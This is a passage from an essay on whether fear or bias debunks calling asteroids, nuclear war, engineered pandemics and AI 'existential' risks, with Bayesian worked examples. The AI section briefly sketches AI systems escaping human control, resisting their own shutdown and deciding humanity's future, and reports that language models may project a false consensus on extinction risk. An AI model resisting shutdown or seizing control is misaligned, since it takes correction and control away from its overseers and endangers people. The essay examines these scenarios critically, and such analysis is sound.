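3. Nothing else supports calling it existential.
4. So people aren't justified in calling X existential.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, points out that a successful debunking argument can show that people aren't justified in believing something, but gives them no reason to believe the opposite. There may also be an equally good argument against the other side. If people deny that X is an existential risk because they own shares in the company that makes it, their denial is no better supported than a fear that comes from bias.

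### Where a belief comes from

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a claim solely by its origin, as *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) explains. Kahane's example is the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Even if that is true, anyone who wants to reject Marx's views has to find a flaw in the reasons he gave for them.

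Yet the origin of a belief sometimes matters. If you choose a belief by flipping a coin, you have no justification for it. Kahane calls a process "off track" if it doesn't track the truth, and he counts vanity, self-interest and pessimism among such processes. If a mother would admire her son whatever he did, her admiration is no evidence of his merits. The Blog of the APA's *why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) makes the same point using Sigmund Freud's claim that belief in God comes from inherited guilt over a prehistoric crime. Few scientists take this claim seriously, but if it were true it would undermine the belief, because repressed guilt doesn't track whether God exists.

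The cause of a belief can also be a good reason to hold it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and also supports it. Someone who says "you only think that because you're afraid" therefore has to show that the fear wasn't a response to evidence.

Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, distinguish evidence that a belief is false from evidence that its support is weak. For example, if Carlos thinks Bob is a good student because Bob got an A in Alice's class, and then learns that Alice gives everyone an A, he loses his reason for thinking Bob is good but gains no reason to think Bob is bad. Failing grades in Bob's other classes would give him one. Similarly, if you learn that a journalist invented a story about an approaching asteroid,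 you lose your reason to expect an impact. If astronomers measure its orbit and find that it will miss, you have a reason to expect no impact.

### How much a frightened person's opinion is worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible disasters would be existential, so one picked at random has a 10% chance of being existential. A reliable judge applies the label "existential" to 90% of the existential disasters and 10% of the others. She therefore labels 90 of the 100 existential disasters and 90 of the other 900. Half of the disasters she labels are existential, so her label raises the probability from 10% to 50%.

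If 100 of 1,000 disasters are existential, your initial estimate that any one of them is existential should be 10%. A fearful judge labels 90% of the existential disasters as existential, but also 60% of the others. That makes 90 correct labels and 540 false alarms, so her label raises your estimate only to 14%. A judge who labels 60% of each group by drawing lots leaves your estimate at 10%.

In general, if p is your estimate beforehand, t is how often the judge labels disasters that are existential and f is how often the judge labels those that aren't, your estimate after hearing the label should be

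p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

| Judge | Labels existential disasters | Labels other disasters | Your estimate if the judge applies the label | Your estimate if the judge doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Fearful | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Draws lots | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Complacent | 40% | 2% | 69% | 6% |

None of these labels should lower your estimate. Bourget and Mendelovici think you lose a justification for a belief when you learn that the justification is no more likely to hold if the belief is true than if it is false. Only the label from the judge who draws lots meets that condition. The fearful judge's label is still weak evidence. A label would count against a disaster being existential only if the judge applied it more often to disasters that aren't existential than to those that are.

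The right-hand column shows that a fearful person's reassurance is worth listening to. Her warning should raise your estimate that a disaster is existential only from 10% to 14%, but her reassurance should lower it to about 3%. A complacent judge's warning is more informative than her reassurance. She misses most existential disasters, so her reassurance should lower your estimate only to 6%, but she so rarely raises a false alarm that her warning should raise it to 69%.

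These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones without a list of disasters known to be existential, which doesn't exist. People who disagree about AI can also start from very different estimates. But the example gives a critic something definite to argue about. The critic can say how often he thinks a worried person would worry if the risk weren't existential, instead of saying that the person is biased.

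### Whether fear is off track

It is hard to show that people call a risk existential *because* they are afraid. Kahane says that a cause that doesn't track the truth undermines a belief only if it leaves no room for causes that do. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that casts no doubt on the theory of relativity. Likewise, a girl might become an astronomer because a film about an asteroid terrified her, but her fear wouldn't explain where she later found asteroids.

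Fear might also start a belief that good reasons later sustain. Kahane contrasts this with rationalisation, in which the motive that produced the belief also produces the reasons for it. One way to tell them apart is to see whether the belief changes when the evidence does. If the astronomer stops worrying about an asteroid once she knows its orbit, her belief was responding to evidence. Fear is probably sustaining the belief if she finds a new reason to worry each time.

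The experiments on death reminders and dread don't show that either is the main reason people call a risk existential. The people Coleman and colleagues surveyed mostly gave human progress and future generations as their reasons. They may not know their real motives, but a critic who attributes their concern to fear needs evidence.

Fear has some connection to the facts. According to *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, debunkers usually contrast moral beliefs with perception, which evolution plausibly made reliable because our ancestors benefited from seeing accurately. Fear of things that kill resembles perception in this respect. Someone who feared cliffs and snakes lived longer because cliffs and snakes are dangerous. But our ancestors gained nothing from distinguishing a disaster that kills 99% of humanity from one that kills everyone. If dread levels off at about a hundred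 deaths, it may be a fair guide to whether something could kill you but a very poor guide to whether humanity would recover.

Some philosophers reply to debunking arguments by looking for a common cause. Bhogal gives the example of a parent who believes she should feed her child. The belief evolved because feeding children helps them survive, which may also be what makes feeding them good. If so, it is no coincidence that the belief is true. Fear of disasters may work the same way up to a point, because death is both what we evolved to avoid and a large part of what makes a disaster bad. This reply does not extend to a permanent dictatorship that kills nobody.

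Silva (2016) notes that learning where a belief came from can even strengthen it. If you discover that your vague unease about a laboratory began when you read an inspector's report on its broken seals, you have more reason to trust the unease.

Even if fear were the only cause of a belief and told us nothing about the facts, the belief could still be justified. In an example from Bourget and Mendelovici, a random cosmic event makes a child, Gabby, believe that ripe Gala apples are red, and nothing can change her mind. As an adult she sees plenty of red Gala apples. Her experiences don't cause or sustain the belief, but they justify it, so learning about the cosmic event needn't make her doubt it. Whether fear discredits the label "existential" therefore depends mostly on whether anything else supports the label, which varies from risk to risk.

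### Evidence that doesn't depend on fear

The case for calling a very large asteroid impact existential does not depend on people's fear of one. The asteroid that probably killed off the dinosaurs was about ten kilometres wide. An impact that size throws up enough dust and soot to darken the sky, killing plants and then the animals that depend on them. *Extinction of the human species* reports that astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and that the chance of one hitting the Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000.

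The weakest part of this case is the evidence on whether people would survive. Ord thinks a ten-kilometre asteroid would carry a high risk of extinction, but that humanity might survive. Some researchers expect at least a few populations would. A smaller asteroid would be less likely to kill everyone. The evidence is still good enough to call the largest impacts existential, but they are so unlikely that the label alone is a poor reason to spend a great deal of money on guarding against them.

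The evidence on nuclear war is weaker. The main route to a global catastrophe is a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. One team estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and a war between the United States and Russia more than five billion. Another team expected much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats.

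Someone who thinks civilisation would probably recover from a nuclear war shouldn't call the war an existential catastrophe. If failing to recover means losing the whole future, the war meets Greaves's definition only if the chance of recovery is below 10% at her preferred threshold, or below 50% at the lower one. But nuclear war can still be an existential *risk*. If there is a 5% chance that civilisation never recovers, starting a war creates a 5% risk of an existential catastrophe.

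Natural diseases seem very unlikely to kill everyone. Infection contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. However, epidemics killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Someone designing a pathogen could also combine properties that rarely occur together in nature, such as a long period without symptoms and a high death rate. In 2024, leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life, because immune systems might fail to stop them. A few people have also wanted to cause a catastrophe. The Aum Shinrikyo cult, which hoped to kill everyone except its members, tried to make a weapon from anthrax and carried out nerve gas attacks in Japan.

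These facts show that an engineered pandemic could be extraordinarily bad, but they provide little evidence about how likely one is to kill everyone. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next century, while Snyder-Beattie and Millett call extinction from this cause extremely unlikely. The label is reasonable for the worst designs biologists can describe, but not for engineered pandemics in general.

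There are no past cases to count for AI, so people have to rely more on argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives one such argument. AI systems already do much of the work of building better AI systems, so each improvement could speed up the next until they are far more intelligent than people. They could also copy themselves and become far more numerous. Countries racing to build such systems first have a reason to neglect safety, and if they lose control of the systems, the systems could decide humanity's future. The systems could be dangerous without hating anyone, like the factory system that prevents its own shutdown, and might change the environment in ways that people couldn't survive.

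Rendall and his co-authors acknowledge doubts about the speed of this process, since even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change the world. Expert opinion offers some support for the argument. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. But a critic who thinks researchers are frightened, or are advertising their work, will discount the survey.

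Still, anyone who accepts the sceptics' estimate for AI and calls asteroids an existential risk should call AI one too. The sceptics' median estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's study was 0.12%, more than a hundred times the chance of a large asteroid impact in the next century. The asteroid figure is based on measurement, but the AI figure is a judgement and could be far too high or far too low.

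### Changing the definition, the moral theory and the judge

If a risk deserves the label only under one person's definition, under one moral theory or in one group's opinion, bias could easily explain why that person or group uses it. The table shows whether each risk still deserves the label under other definitions, under other moral theories and in other groups' opinions.

| Risk | Extinction or value-based definition | Different moral theories | Different judges |
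|---|---|---|---|
| Very large asteroid | Counts on both if nobody survives | Very bad on nearly all of them | Agree about orbits, less about survivors |
| Nuclear war | Probably fails the first, may meet the second | Depends on the weight of future people | Disagree about soot and recovery |
| Engineered pandemic | The worst designs might meet both | Very bad on nearly all of them if it kills everyone | Range from "extremely low" to 1 in 30 |
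| AI takeover | Meets the first if everyone dies; the second depends on what replaces us | Depends on the value of AI lives | Range from about 0.1% to 20% |

Tom, who holds a person-affecting view, could surprisingly apply the label to some disasters that Ruth, who counts everyone who might ever live, would not call existential. Suppose a nuclear war kills five billion of the eight billion people alive, and civilisation then recovers completely. For Ruth, that is a terrible loss but a tiny fraction of the future's value. If Tom counts only people alive now, the war destroys about 63% of what matters to him, which is above the 50% threshold.

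The table separates two disagreements about AI. A takeover that killed everyone would count as extinction, whatever anyone felt about AI. Someone persuaded by Barnett's argument might deny that it would be existential on the value-based definition, because the AIs could go on to live well. The sceptics mostly doubt that any of this will happen soon. Evidence that people fear AI doesn't settle either disagreement.

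### Whether wanting to survive is a bias

Some people would say that they call extinction an existential catastrophe because they want humanity to survive, and see nothing wrong with that. Their desire can't be false, but the belief that survival is *worth* wanting might still be open to a debunking argument. Kahane quotes Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter, who argue that evolution makes us care more about our own pain and death than about other people's, whether or not we have any special reason to. How strongly we care is therefore poor evidence that we have such a reason.

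Kahane replies that arguments of this kind assume objectivism, the view that facts about value don't depend on what anyone cares about. If value comes from what people care about, there is no independent fact for our evolved attitudes to get wrong, and humanity's wish to survive is part of what makes survival valuable. If objectivism is true, the argument is hard to limit to survival, because evolution also shaped our concern for other people and our dislike of pain.

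If evolution discredits our concern for our families, extending that concern impartially to everyone who will ever live doesn't rescue it, even though there is no obvious evolutionary reason for us to care about strangers a million years from now. Kahane compares this to a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his own garden. His garden isn't special, so he would be more consistent if he counted all the grass in the world, but if counting grass is pointless, there is no point in counting more of it.

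Buhler (2025), in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, argues that to know whether preventing extinction does more good than harm in the long run, we would have to judge, among other things, whether people will keep farming animals that suffer, whether they will spread wildlife to other planets, and whether another civilisation would do better in our place. Getting these questions wrong never made anyone less likely to survive or reproduce, so Buhler concludes that we should be agnostic. In a second post, *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, he suggests that evolutionary pressure to favour having children might have made people optimistic about the future.

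Buhler's doubt is more serious than a similar doubt about physics would be. Evolution didn't select anyone for correct beliefs about black holes either, but physicists have learned a good deal about them by checking their theories against observations. Nobody can check whether humanity's next million years will be good. Buhler's evolutionary explanation of optimism is much less secure. We can just as easily imagine evolution making people indifferent to the distant future, because their ancestors had to feed their children in the present. His argument also doesn't change the fact that extinction would kill everyone alive, and we don't need to predict the next million years to know that this would be bad for them.

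The wish to survive can therefore properly affect what a person counts as valuable (the V in Greaves's formula), but it is not evidence of how much soot a war would produce or how an AI system would behave.

### Counting independent opinions

Agreement among judges is strong evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. If you think a disaster has a 10% chance of being existential, and ten fearful judges who each assessed it separately all call it existential, your estimate should rise to about 86%. If all ten got their fear from the same film, it should rise only to 14%, the same as if you had heard from just one of them.

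In November 2026, Kauk reported in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that 241 language models from 33 developers agreed very closely on how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers, who were asked the same question in 2023, ran from 0% to 70%.

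Kauk concludes that the 241 models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models learned from human writing, which includes published surveys of experts, and their training data may have included the question itself and people's answers to it. They referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. Their developers had also trained them in how to respond to people. Kauk warns that AI systems may give people the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist.

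Two results are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising for a typical model from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Models that reasoned for longer gave roughly the same best guess but a range with a higher upper end. Kauk raises the possibility that models are beginning to understand what they can do, which would make their estimates better evidence, but he doesn't think the study shows this. Capable models may just remember more of what worried experts have written. He suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

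Human experts aren't fully independent of one another either, since many have read the same books and work with the same people. Cremer and Kemp argue that the study of existential risk has this problem. They say a small group set the field's definitions and methods based on transhumanist, utilitarian and longtermist values that few people share. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, let alone utilitarians. In another, which 760 members of a transhumanist association answered, 90% of the respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. A few very rich donors also provided much of the field's money.

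Cremer and Kemp's best example is technological stagnation. Many people would find it absurd to put a world where people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years in the same category as one that ends in nuclear war. The label also matters because governments could use the threat of extinction to justify authoritarian measures or a pre-emptive war.

Critics who object that a view of existential risk is unrepresentative concede that this doesn't make it wrong. An asteroid's orbit is the same whoever calculates it, and most of the people Coleman and colleagues surveyed thought extinction would be bad. The objection is therefore much stronger against calling stagnation existential than against calling a large asteroid impact existential. AI falls somewhere in between. People don't have to be transhumanists to want to avoid being killed by a machine, but if most of those estimating the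 risk belong to one social circle, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study what could cause extinction separately from the ethics of extinction, and to give the public more say. The separation should work well for questions such as how far a virus could spread. It can't fully work for a permanent dictatorship, because calling one a catastrophe requires some view of what people have lost. Researchers can at least say which values they are using, so that readers with other values can redo the assessment. Public deliberation can help decide which risks deserve money, but voting can't establish how likely any of them are. People from outside the field may also notice dangers that insiders have missed.

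### Looking for bias on both sides

You are at a high-school music contest and think that Kirsten played better than Aksel. The man next to you disagrees, and you then learn he is Aksel's father. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses this example from the philosopher David Christensen to ask when we can discount what a biased person tells us. It seems reasonable to discount the father's opinion. But suppose he is also a professional contest judge who has trained himself not to favour his own students. Finding a possible source of bias isn't enough to discount someone's opinion if something else might counteract the bias.

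People are also much better at finding bias in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. We judge other people by what they do, but we judge ourselves by looking into our own minds, where we usually can't see bias. In one experiment, students who disagreed with the American president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more biased by self-interest than students who agreed with him did. Ballantyne compares us to a pilot flying a small plane at high altitude. Lack of oxygen can ruin her judgement while she feels perfectly well, so she needs an oxygen detector to check whether she can trust her own thinking.

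Yudkowsky worries that teaching people about bias could make them reason worse. He cites experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disliked, and reading both sides left them further apart. The effect was stronger in those who knew more about politics, because they could produce more counterarguments. Learning about overconfidence, anchoring and the conjunction fallacy also gives someone more ways to attack an argument. Yudkowsky thinks each new bias she learns about makes her "that much stupider" if she looks for it only in people she disagrees with.

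His remedy is to check comforting ideas as carefully as disturbing ones, and to keep returning to the facts. A critic who calls a novel about an asteroid strike naive and apocalyptic still has to study astronomy to find out how often asteroids hit the Earth. A reader who discounts a researcher's warning about AI because the researcher seems frightened should scrutinize whoever told her not to worry just as closely, and ask how likely that person would be to say the same thing if AI were dangerous.
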